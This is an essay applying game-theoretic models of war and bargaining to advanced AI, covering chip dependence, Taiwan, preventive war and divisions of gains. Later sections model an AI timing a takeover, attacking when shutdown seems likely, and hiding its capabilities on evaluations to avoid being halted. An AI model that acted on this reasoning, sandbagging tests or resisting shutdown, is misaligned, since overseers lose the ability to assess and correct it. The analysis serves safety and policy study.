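Dependence on trade can keep the peace for decades and then contribute to a war. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the outcome depends more on the trade a state expects in future than on the trade it has now. A dependent state that expects to keep its access has much to lose by fighting. If it expects to be cut off, it has much less to lose and may try to secure what it needs by force.

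Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. This left the Japanese navy using up reserves it could not replace. Japan attacked in December, and within months it had captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Retreating engineers had wrecked many of the wells and refineries, but by 1943 Japan had restored production to about three-quarters of its pre-war level. American submarines then sank many of the tankers that carried the oil home.

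The embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, so it can't fully explain the war. But it did make waiting more harmful to Japan, which is central to Copeland's theory.

Suppose a holder pays 5 a year for an input worth 15, gaining 10 a year from trade. If it values each year's gain at 95 per cent of the previous year's, secure access is worth 10/0.05 = 200. Seizing the source costs 40 and is certain to succeed. The holder then pays nothing for the input, but the input yields only a fraction r of its former value, so seizure is worth 15r/0.05 − 40, or 300r − 40. A holder with secure access therefore seizes only if this exceeds 200, which requires r to be above 0.8.

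Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the supplier cuts the holder off for good, and that by the time this happens the holder would be too weak to seize anything. Trade is then worth only about 42, and the holder seizes if r is above 0.27.

If the holder could attack just as easily after being cut off, it would do better to wait. The threshold for attacking today would then stay at 0.8, however likely the cut-off was. An expected embargo is therefore most dangerous when it would also weaken the holder's ability to fight, as an oil embargo does.

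A high price can also give the holder reason to seize. If the supplier charged 12 instead of 5, secure access would be worth 60, and the holder would seize if r were above a third. The owner of a chokepoint can charge more than other suppliers, but only up to the price at which seizure becomes the holder's better option.

In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig tested how trade affects conflict, using data on pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world, because losing each other's trade would then hurt them less. The study tries to correct for the possibility that countries may trade less because they expect to fight.

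A holder of advanced AI that found a second supplier of chips would have less reason to capture the first supplier, but it would also lose less if a war destroyed the first one.

### Resources near a border

Unlike workers, oil in the ground can't flee or refuse to work, so its owner can protect it only by fighting or by wrecking the wells. *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), by Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, found that two countries were more likely to fight if at least one had oil, and more likely still if the oil was near their shared border. If both had oil, conflict was more likely when one country's fields were much closer to the border than the other's.

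Distance probably matters because an army can more easily capture and hold an oil field that is just across the border. When both countries have oil near the border, each also risks losing its own. The total amount of oil may therefore matter less than whether one side has more to gain than the other from advancing.

Chip plants and data centres are also fixed in place, and some are within reach of a rival's forces. Unlike oilfields, they can stop producing anything useful if a few parts or people are missing.

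### Taiwan's chip plants

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its leading chip plants. The journalist Craig Addison argued in *Silicon Shield* (2001) that the island's technology industry protects it, because China would hurt its own economy by attacking and the United States would have a strong reason to defend a supplier it needs.

Some people in China take the opposite view. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a state-backed Chinese think tank, said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China must take Taiwan and seize TSMC. She was not announcing government policy. Her argument resembles Copeland's theory, in which a buyer turns to force because it expects to lose access.

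China probably could not use the plants. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. That dependence is real, though Liu also had an interest in discouraging an attack. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely.

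Captured plants would probably produce almost nothing at first, though output might later rise. China could study the captured machines and put pressure on the engineers who had not escaped. Former TSMC staff have already helped SMIC, China's main chipmaker, to advance. As Chinese toolmakers improve, China will need Taiwan's plants less, but it will also be better able to repair and supply them if it captures them.

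Even plants that nobody could operate might be a target, because closing them would hurt the United States. Export controls make them a more tempting target. In November 2024, the United States ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that such restrictions leave China with less to lose if the plants are destroyed, while the United States comes to depend on them more. He would let Chinese companies use TSMC and instead restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

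His argument is strongest if Beijing sees AI as a contest in which an American loss is a Chinese gain. If it cares mainly about its own economy, the controls remove only part of what it would lose in a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would reduce China's GDP by about 17 per cent in the first year, compared with about 7 per cent for the United States. Those figures include lost trade and financial disruption as well as lost chips.

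Supporters of the controls can reply that selling China more chips would also strengthen the country that might attack. The United States partly changed course in December 2025, when it said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers. But it could still withdraw the licences, so China has reason to doubt that its access will last and to replace foreign chips.

In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan and the United States plan to disable TSMC's plants if China invaded, making Taiwan a less attractive target. The threat would reduce the output China could expect to retain, but it would add little deterrence if the plants would stop anyway. It would also not deter China if China wanted the plants closed, and Taiwan would be threatening to wreck its own most important industry.

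New chip plants outside Taiwan also change the incentive to seize the island. By March 2025, TSMC had pledged to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where it eventually expects to have about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity. In September 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called for the United States to make half of the chips it now gets from Taiwan, and Taiwan's government refused. Under a trade agreement the two sides announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least another $250 billion in the United States.

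Many people in Taiwan fear that the United States will be less willing to defend the island once America can make its own chips. Lutnick argued that the United States could protect Taiwan better if it depended on the island less. Both could be right, because an America with its own plants would have less reason to fight for Taiwan's but could better sustain a long war. China would also gain less by closing Taiwan's plants once the American ones were running. If China aims to hurt American AI, that gives it some reason to act before the American plants are finished.

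Chips are unlikely to decide whether China tries to seize Taiwan. China had claimed the island for decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and its reasons are mainly political. Taiwan's chip plants affect how much each side would lose in a war, and perhaps when China would choose to fight one, but China would probably still want the island if it had no chip industry.

### When dependence deters and when it tempts

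A holder that depends on an input is most likely to stay peaceful if the input's owner can easily withhold or destroy it and the holder expects to keep buying it at a tolerable price. ASML's ability to build new lithography machines comes close to meeting both conditions for most buyers. An attacker would have to keep the company, its engineers and hundreds of suppliers in several countries working together, and would probably end up with fewer machines than it could have bought.

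Dependence is most likely to tempt a holder to seize an input if the input can't be moved, would still work under coercion, and is about to be cut off. For a government, a data centre in its own country could meet all three conditions. The government could surround the building and order the crew to keep it running, and it might expect to lose access if a court ruled against it or it lost an election. If the owners could quickly erase the models or disable the chips, the government would gain less by seizing the site, but it would also have a reason to act without warning.

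The owner of an input has bargaining power because it can cut the holder off. The threat of an embargo works best when the holder can avoid one by behaving well. If the holder expects an embargo whatever it does, the threat no longer restrains it and may give it a reason to attack while it still can.

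## How shifting power and hidden strength can bring a fight forward

Suppliers can also have reason to act early. If an AI holder needs chipmakers today but will manage without them in five years, the chipmakers and their governments have bargaining power they expect to lose. They may use force to protect it, even if they would have lived in peace with a holder that always needed them or never did.

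### Why a promise may not prevent a fight

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Powell (2006) explained how a commitment problem can lead two sides to fight even when each knows exactly how strong the other is.

This example applies Powell's reasoning to invented numbers. Two sides divide an output of 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, each loses 10, and the winner keeps all the output from then on. The declining side would have a 0.7 probability of winning this year, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it.

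By next year, the rising side's chance of winning will have grown from 0.3 to 0.9. Fighting would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to it, so it will accept nothing below 80, which leaves at most 20 for the declining side. Even if the rising side hands over all of this year's output, the declining side ends up with at most 120, so it attacks now.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining side 140 over the two years and the rising side 60 to a fight now, which is worth only 50 to the rising side. But the deal requires the rising side to hand over 40 next year, when it would need to hand over only 20. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides know such a guarantee will be worthless once the rising side dominates.

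If the rising side's chance of winning grows only to 0.6, it can insist on just 50 next year. The declining side can then get up to 150 without fighting, so it waits. If the chance grows to 0.8, the declining side does equally well by fighting or waiting.

| Rising side's chance of winning, this year and next | What fighting now is worth to the other side | The most the other side can get at peace | Does it attack? |
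|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.3 | 130 | 150 | No |
| 0.9, then 0.9 | 10 | 30 | No |
| 0.3, then 0.6 | 130 | 150 | No |
| 0.3, then 0.9 | 130 | 120 | Yes |

Suppose the rising side is an AI holder whose chance of winning is low while it depends on the other side and high once it doesn't. The first row then describes a holder that stays dependent, and the second describes one that is already independent. The other side is far worse off in the second row, but attacking would leave it even worse off. In the last row, the other side attacks because it still has something to protect and expects to lose it.

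Powell's general rule compares how much more the rising side will be able to secure by force with how much a fight would waste. In the last row, the amount it can secure rises by 30, from 50 to 80, while a fight this year wastes 20.

He also works through a version with no final year. Suppose both sides are very patient and a fraction r of output survives a war, whoever wins. The declining side attacks if the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by more than

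(1 − r)/r

An increase of 0.11 is enough at r = 0.9, but it takes 0.25 at r = 0.8 and 0.67 at r = 0.6. If half of output or less would survive, no increase is large enough. Low retained output therefore discourages preventive attacks as well as attacks for gain, at least by attackers who want the output. A state that fears for its survival might attack even if it expected to capture nothing.

The same reasoning applies within countries, and Powell finds it in models of coups, civil wars and transitions to democracy. He also thinks it explains fights over things that cannot be divided. Two governments could draw lots for control of a single AI system, with the odds set to match their chances in a war, and both would do better than by fighting. But the loser could refuse to hand the system over.

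The possibility of a surprise attack can create the same problem even if neither side is growing stronger. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Powell's reasoning that when striking first gives a large advantage, a side that holds back lets that advantage pass to its opponent, which is like suddenly losing power.

These results depend on victory being permanent. Suppose that in the last row a victory this year won only this year's output, and the rising side recovered in time to have its 0.9 chance of winning next year. Attacking now would be worth 60 this year and at most 20 next year, and that total of 80 is well below the 120 available at peace. For this reason, destroying data centres that a rival could rebuild in a year might be a poor investment.

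### How often the fear of decline leads to war

In 1958, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski made shifting power central to the study of war with what became *power transition theory*. He argued that industrialisation can change the balance of power faster than the international order adapts, and that war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order catches up with the state that leads it. Organski expected the rising state to start the war, whereas in Powell's model the declining state does.

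A rising state is less dangerous if it is content with the existing order. Goldstein notes that a productive trading relationship may give it less reason to demand new terms. Lasting mutual dependence could help in this way, but trade with a holder that is about to stop buying gives no such reassurance.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Goldstein cites several cases in which a sudden shift in power raised the danger of war, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904, its plans to modernise its army and railways by 1917, and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon.

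However, these lists start from conflicts and leave out shifts in power that passed peacefully. Britain did not attack the United States as American industry overtook its own, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from building their first nuclear weapons. Organski and Jacek Kugler included peaceful cases in *The War Ledger* (1980). They found wars in about half of the cases since 1870 in which one of the strongest states was overtaking another. There were only about ten such cases, so that rate is a weak basis for predictions about AI.

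The speed of a power shift probably matters as much as its size. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that when power shifts gradually, the two sides can often keep adjusting the bargain. Suppose the 200 units of output in the example come in four periods of 50, and the rising side's chance of winning climbs from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The declining side can then get up to 135 at peace, slightly more than the 130 it expects from an immediate fight. If the chance instead jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 right after the first period, the declining side can get at most 75 at peace.

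Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power over time: developers keep training them with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help to improve AI. The evidence for sudden jumps is mixed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that many of these jumps disappear when researchers score the same tests with partial credit. But steady progress on tests could still produce a sudden shift in power if one more improvement let a system do without the last group of people it needed.

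### Who has reason to act early

Suppliers and workers whom AI will soon replace are in the position of the declining side. Their most obvious option is to stop cooperating. Engineers who expect an AI to learn their jobs can refuse to train it, and a government can block exports of a machine while the buyer has no substitute. A holder that loses its supplies may respond by seizing control. Rival governments can also threaten force, and some may fear losing more than income.

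A holder that is ahead can also be a declining side. Suppose a government's AI gives it a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year, but it expects rivals to catch up enough to cut that chance to 0.1 next year. It faces the same choice as the declining side in the example, and attacks. But unless it already needs few people outside its command, its retained output may be too low to make an attack worthwhile. A leading holder is therefore most dangerous if it becomes largely independent of outsiders before rivals catch up.

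Fear of expropriation can also bring a fight forward. Suppose a company expects to earn 50 from its AI this year and 50 next year, and could attempt a seizure worth 85. It prefers peace, which is worth 100. If it then learns of a 60 per cent chance that the government will take its systems next year without paying, peace is worth only 70, and the company would gain by acting first.

A holder that is still getting stronger usually gains by waiting. In the main example, the rising side can get 50 by fighting this year and at least 80 by waiting until next year. Saklakov's model omits this gain from waiting.

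One can adapt his formulas to include it. This example keeps the AI's patience and the 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period from his main example. It assumes that a takeover costs nothing, has a 50 per cent chance of success now and a 90 per cent chance in ten periods, and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Trying to take over now is worth 49.5 and cooperating for ever is worth about 50, but cooperating for ten periods and then trying to take over is worth about 82, so an AI like this would cooperate until its chances had improved.

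If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down each period, waiting is worth only about 34, and it does best by attacking at once. Closer supervision makes it harder for a hostile AI to build strength, but an AI that expects to be shut down soon has more reason to risk an early attempt.

### When people can still halt AI

Mohseni applies Powell's reasoning to people who are deciding whether to let AI become more capable and more independent. After a first period of bargaining, they can either halt the transition and keep the existing bargain, or let it continue and have to bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if the later bargain would give them less than the existing one.

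Halting AI progress may waste a great deal. Suppose people now get 50 of a total output of 100. Continued progress would raise output to 1,000, but a far stronger AI would leave people only 30. People would therefore halt progress, even though both sides would gain if people got 100 of the 1,000 instead. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in the first period to a later split of output, people would never halt when both sides could gain from continuing.

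An AI that cared enough about people wouldn't need to bind itself. In his model, how much it must care depends on how good the first bargain was, because people have to do at least as well later. In the earlier example, a holder had to put a weight of 0.87 on people's welfare to leave them as well off as before AI. If the first bargain had already made people 27 per cent better off, an AI in that position would need a weight of about 0.93 before people agreed to continue.

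People can find a moderately caring AI harder to accept than an indifferent one. In an example Mohseni computed, halts that left both sides worse off were more common with moderate alignment than with none, because moderate alignment improved the first bargain and gave people more to lose.

Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI while people can still halt it, because they would have to negotiate any later arrangement with a stronger party. His model assumes that people can act together and that a halt lasts. But a government that halts its own AI may only give a rival time to catch up, so halting is also a problem between states.

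### Rivals who fear a monopoly

Some people in the United States want to build artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, before China does. They expect it to give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this belief makes the race self-defeating. If superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, a rival that expected this would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.

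They see only three ways in which the leading state could race without a serious risk of such an attack. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race them. It might keep its progress secret, but its data centres, power use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the leading state would have no lead that let it slow down for safety. If rivals can steal the results by spying, the leader loses its advantage, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

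A government might race anyway. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so if it cares only about national survival, it builds. But if an agreement that each side could check reduced the chance of China building to 5 per cent, the same government would hold back.

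Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state expects to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

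The result depends on a low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. If it were above 10, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. A government that was confident of controlling superintelligence might value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman reply that the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage also makes control harder. This is plausible, but it would deter a government only if the government believed it.

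### Reassuring a rival

A leading state could also promise not to use its advantage against others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, since an attacker would have to be nearly certain of preventing nuclear retaliation. A rival might still attack because it feared such an advantage.

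Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The *type shift problem* is that the country's intentions may change. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president once domination becomes easy.

The model compares a restrained government, which gains nothing by dominating its rival, with an aggressive one. Suppose domination is worth 100 to the aggressive government. It will pay 30 in advance to look peaceful, because it still expects to come out 70 ahead. The rival therefore can't tell from the payment which kind of government it faces. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if the penalty is at least 100 and the government will still have to pay it when it is strong.

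One speculative option is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A powerful enough United States might take them back by force, though it would then have to attack two places at once. Another option is to build AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and a rival would also have to check that no secret system existed and that the AI would not help build a successor without the same limits.

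The United States may be able to avoid a preventive attack without fully reassuring its rival. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 30 in a preventive war. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use it, the rival attacks. But if it sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, the chance of domination falls to 15 per cent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5), and it waits. Patell and Guest similarly conclude that reassurance is very hard if the rival is sure of the danger, but more feasible if it has realistic doubts.

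The main government step towards reassurance in 2026 has been diplomatic. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange is due by November.

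An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident, or an AI acting without orders, for an attack, but it wouldn't stop either side from using a future advantage. Patell and Guest think private assurances prove little, because an aggressive government can give them as easily as a restrained one. But they also think that repeated contact gives some evidence of whether intentions are changing, and that governments need such channels to negotiate stronger commitments.

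### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI, and that governments should make this threat clear enough to deter such bids. They called the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

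In the two-year example, the declining side only needs to keep the rising side's chance of winning next year at or below 0.8, which doesn't require winning a war. If the rising side expects the declining side to manage this, it has little reason to invest in a faster rise, and nobody fights. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro had already made a similar argument about preventive war in general. They pointed out that large and rapid shifts in power usually come from military investments, which a threat of attack can deter if the side making the threat can see them.

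Critics doubt that rivals can see enough of each other's AI projects. Suppose the declining side can't tell whether its rival's chance of winning will grow to 0.6 or 0.9. Waiting is worth up to 150 in the first case and 120 in the second, while attacking is worth 130. The declining side therefore attacks if it thinks the larger increase is more than two-thirds likely. If it correctly puts that likelihood at 70 per cent, it attacks, and there is a 30 per cent chance that better information would have prevented the war.

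Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND were among those who questioned whether the arrangement would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. AI progress may never cross a line as obvious as a nuclear attack. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly, and a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate. States that expect sabotage have reason to hide and protect their projects, which makes the projects harder to monitor.

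Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack over AI is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end and a 2025 paper by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. No state has yet fought a war to stop a rival's AI, so neither view has been tested directly.

### Misjudging an AI's strength

Fights can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing an output of 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting. The holder thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it demands at least 60. The other side puts the holder's chance at 40 per cent and will concede at most 50, so no division satisfies both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if their estimates of the holder's chance differ by 20 percentage points or less.

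Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI systems. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war. Nobody has fought a war against an AI, and some weapons that work on people, such as germs, would not affect it. An AI might also make decisions far faster than people can, and its developers might be unable to work out its strategies by examining its inner workings.

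Goldstein concedes that this uncertainty need not lead to war, because two sides that both know little might agree that the odds are about even. But he also argues that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, that people may refuse to believe an AI could resist them at all, and that bluffs may work better when both sides know so little. If both sides instead underestimate their own chances, a deal becomes easier.

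An AI and its overseers may also struggle to strike lasting bargains, because the terms can change who is stronger. An AI might want permission to improve itself, but even a small improvement would make it stronger in the next negotiation. People might want a reliable off-switch, which would make the AI weaker. It is hard to find a compromise on either that leaves the balance of power unchanged.

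If a war did start, people and AI systems might also find it hard to limit. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that escalates alone gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. So limiting the war is worthwhile for one side only if the other is more likely than not to do the same. Without shared focal points such as borders, each side may have little reason to expect the other to limit the war.

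### Why a capable AI might hide its strength

If people will halt any AI they find to be highly capable, every capable AI that wants to keep running has reason to look weak. Mohseni shows that this holds regardless of how well the AI is aligned. A friendly AI that expects to do a lot of good has as much to lose from being halted as a hostile one that plans to take over.

Let V be what the AI gains if it continues, and η the chance that evaluators notice if it hides its capability. The AI hides its capability if it has to give up less than (1 − η)V to do so. If V = 100 and evaluators catch 60 per cent of such attempts, it hides if it has to give up less than 40. If they catch 95 per cent, that threshold falls to 5.

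In Mohseni's model, all highly capable systems hide their abilities if the cost is below that limit and such systems are not too common. People then cannot infer how capable an AI is from a low score, and catching an AI hiding its abilities is not evidence that it has bad intentions. If highly capable systems were common, people might halt every system without waiting for the test results.

Researchers have shown that language models can hide capability by deliberately underperforming on tests when prompted or trained to. This doesn't show that models do so to avoid being halted, which would also require an AI to care about continuing and to understand the rule it faces.

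Mohseni recommends that people not base a decision to halt on capability alone. In the model, rewarding disclosure could also help. Suppose that an AI that revealed its strength would be halted but receive something worth 50 to it, while one caught hiding its strength would get nothing. With V = 100 and a 60 per cent chance of detection, hiding is worth at most 40, so the AI would disclose. But it would have to trust people to give it the reward after halting it.

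### When each side expects the other to attack

Saklakov extends his comparison of cooperation and takeover to a game in which people also choose. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI loses nothing by attacking people who trust it, he finds no stable peaceful outcome. People who understand the AI's incentives shut it down, and an AI that expects this tries to attack first.

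His conclusion assumes that both sides know each other's incentives. Like his basic model, it also assumes that the AI would be certain to succeed in taking over and doesn't need people, so it may not hold for an AI that could fail or that depends on people.

People's fear of an AI can also change its incentives. If the AI is as patient as before and would lose 20 periods' reward by taking over, it cooperates unless its chance of being shut down is above about 0.27 per cent per period. If people became more suspicious and raised that chance from 0.1 to 1 per cent, they would give the AI a reason to attack that it didn't have before.

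Even if an AI would be worse off attacking people who trust it, they may still shut it down because they can't be sure it is peaceful. Suppose people value continued cooperation at 100, shutting the AI down at 60 and a successful takeover at −1,000. They do better by shutting it down if they think the chance that it will attack is above about 4 per cent. A peaceful AI would have to convince them that the chance is lower, and cooperating may not be enough if hostile systems can cooperate in the same way.

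## How the division of gains changes the temptation to fight

A holder that could win everything by force may still be content with what it has, depending partly on how the parties divide the gains from AI. The division determines how much more a winner would get, who on the winning side would enjoy it, how much potential recruits can earn from ordinary work, and whether those who get little have reason to revolt.

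### How much a holder wants more

Suppose an economy is worth 1,000 and the holder peacefully owns 100 of it. If the holder tries to seize the rest by force, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting everything and is left with 1 if it fails. On average, the attempt leaves it with about 800, eight times what it has now.

A holder that values wealth in proportion to its amount compares 800 with 100 and attacks. Another holder might value every tenfold increase equally, so that the value of wealth is its logarithm. In base 10, 1,000 is worth 3, 100 is worth 2 and 1 is worth 0. The attempt is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 2 for the alternative, so this holder also attacks, but the margin is much smaller.

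Another holder might value wealth w at 1 − e^(−w/10), which levels off early. With 20 units, it has 86 per cent of the satisfaction that wealth can give it, and with 100 it has more than 99.99 per cent. The attempt is worth only 0.82 to it, less than the 0.86 it gets from 20 units, so it stays peaceful.

| How the holder values wealth | Value of peace | Value of the attempt | Attacks if its chance of success is above | At an 80% chance, stays peaceful if it owns more than |
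|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 | 800 | 10% | 800 |
| By its logarithm | 2 | 2.4 | 67% | 251 |
| Levelling off early | almost 1 | 0.82 | 99.995% | 17 |

The last column also shows how much the others would have to hand over to keep the holder from fighting, which is 700 units for the proportional holder and about 150 for the logarithmic one.

As the share of the economy that would survive a seizure falls, the logarithmic holder is deterred before the proportional holder. If only 30 per cent survived, success would bring 300, and the attempt would be worth 1.98 to the logarithmic holder, slightly less than peace. The proportional holder would still attack, because it would expect 240.

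Growth can make the logarithmic holder more or less willing to attack. If AI raised the economy to 10,000 while the holder still had 100, it would attack at any chance of success above 50 per cent. If the holder's own wealth also grew tenfold, it would need a chance above 75 per cent, because it would have more to lose.

Even a holder that values additional resources less and less may attack out of fear. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that somebody will cut its holdings from 100 to 1, it values peace at only 0.73, less than it values trying to seize control.

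It is hard to say which of these attitudes real holders have. Companies come closest to valuing wealth in proportion to its amount, since shareholders who own small stakes in many firms want each firm to maximise its expected profit. But these shareholders also own stakes in the firms that a seizure would ruin.

Many rulers want glory, security or the triumph of an ideology, and none of these has an obvious limit.

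Whether an AI would keep wanting more resources would depend on its goals. The AI in Salib and Goldstein's example, which searches for prime numbers, could always use another chip. An AI with one limited task might also keep wanting more because, as Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014), it might never be completely sure it had finished. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could go on acquiring resources to recount them.

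A small want that never levels off can also lead a holder to attack when the prize is large enough. Suppose 99 per cent of what a holder cares about levels off early, as in the table's last row, and the remaining 1 per cent grows in proportion to wealth, with 1,000 units of wealth counting as 1. With 100 units in an economy of 1,000, this holder stays peaceful, but it would attack if the economy grew beyond about 22,500 and it still had only 100. A ruler or an AI that seems satisfied today might therefore behave differently after rapid growth.

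### What sparing people would cost

A holder strong enough to take everything might still leave people enough to live on if that meant giving up little. It would have to give up much more at first than later.

Housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take roughly 5 per cent of the world's ice-free land. Growing food takes far more. Farming occupies about 44 per cent of habitable land, according to Our World in Data. A holder that wanted the land for solar panels and factories would give up a lot of it by leaving people as they are, at least until it could feed them from less land.

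A holder that could expand into space would give up very little by leaving people alone. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Leaving people alone might also slow the holder's expansion. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach, so a century's delay would lose the holder about one part in 50 million.

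A holder of advanced AI won't necessarily give others a share of the gains just because the share is small. In *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the Earth's share of sunlight with the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. The owner would not hand $77 to a stranger just because he could easily afford it. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the small size of the share, but a holder that cared about people even slightly might well give it to them.

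The holder might also promise people a share of the economy to improve its chances of winning. Suppose a seizure that leaves people nothing has an 80 per cent chance of success, so its expected value is 800 in an economy of 1,000. If the holder promises people 5 per cent, they may resist less. The holder gains from this promise if it raises the chance of success above 84.2 per cent. If sparing people cost only one part in two billion of the economy, almost any improvement would be enough.

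However, the holder would have to choose early, when sparing people costs the most and people are most able to stop the holder or build a rival AI. People would also have to believe the holder's promise to spare them. Even if the holder kept that promise, people would have lost control of their future.

### Leaders who gain while others pay

Fearon's model sets aside leaders who profit from a war while the rest of their side bears the losses.

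In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) measure a leader's *political bias* by dividing the leader's share of the gains from war by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1.

In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, each country therefore gains 20 and loses 30, including the cost of war. Suppose a ruler bears 5 per cent of his country's losses, or 1.5. If he also gets 5 per cent of the gains, he gains only 1 and stays at peace. If he gets 10 per cent, he gains 2 and attacks. In this example, any ruler attacks if his share of the gains is more than 1.5 times his share of the losses.

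The other country would lose 10 on balance by fighting, so an unbiased leader there would pay up to 10 to prevent the war. A ruler with a bias of 2 accepts a payment of 5, and one with a bias of 3 needs the full 10. If the bias is above 3, no payment the other country would make is enough. For example, a ruler who gets 20 per cent of the gains expects a net 2.5 from war, but only 2 from a payment of 10.

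Larger spoils make a biased ruler harder to buy off. A ruler with a bias of 3 would accept a payment of 10 if the winner took 40, but refuse it if the winner took 60. AI could make the spoils larger if it let a conqueror run captured industries without their workers.

In the model, two unbiased leaders who can make binding deals never go to war. Jackson and Morelli suggest this may help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased. But two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still fight, because peace in the model depends on the absence of bias, not on democracy itself.

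Citizens can also have reason to choose a biased leader. If one country in the example has a leader with a bias of 3 and the other's leader is unbiased, the first country gets a payment of 10 without fighting. If both leaders have a bias of 3, the countries go to war. Investors in an AI company might likewise favour an aggressive chief executive because they expect rivals or governments to give way.

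A leader's bias, meaning his share of the gains from fighting divided by his share of the losses, could be large in a seizure that uses AI. A founder who became a country's ruler would gain most of the power, while shareholders, employees and citizens would bear most of the losses. But if failure would send the leader to prison, his bias could be below 1, which would make him more cautious than the people he leads.

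### What work pays and what there is to steal

Leaders who want to fight usually need recruits, who can choose between fighting and ordinary work. Higher earnings from peaceful work make fighting less attractive (the *opportunity-cost effect*), while a larger prize to seize makes it more attractive (the *rapacity effect*). Economic growth can produce both effects at once, so a richer society is not necessarily more peaceful.

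*Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models an economy with two industries, one using mostly labour and the other mostly capital, such as machines. People can also live by taking what others produce, but each extra raider adds less to the total haul than the one before. People move between work and raiding until both pay the same.

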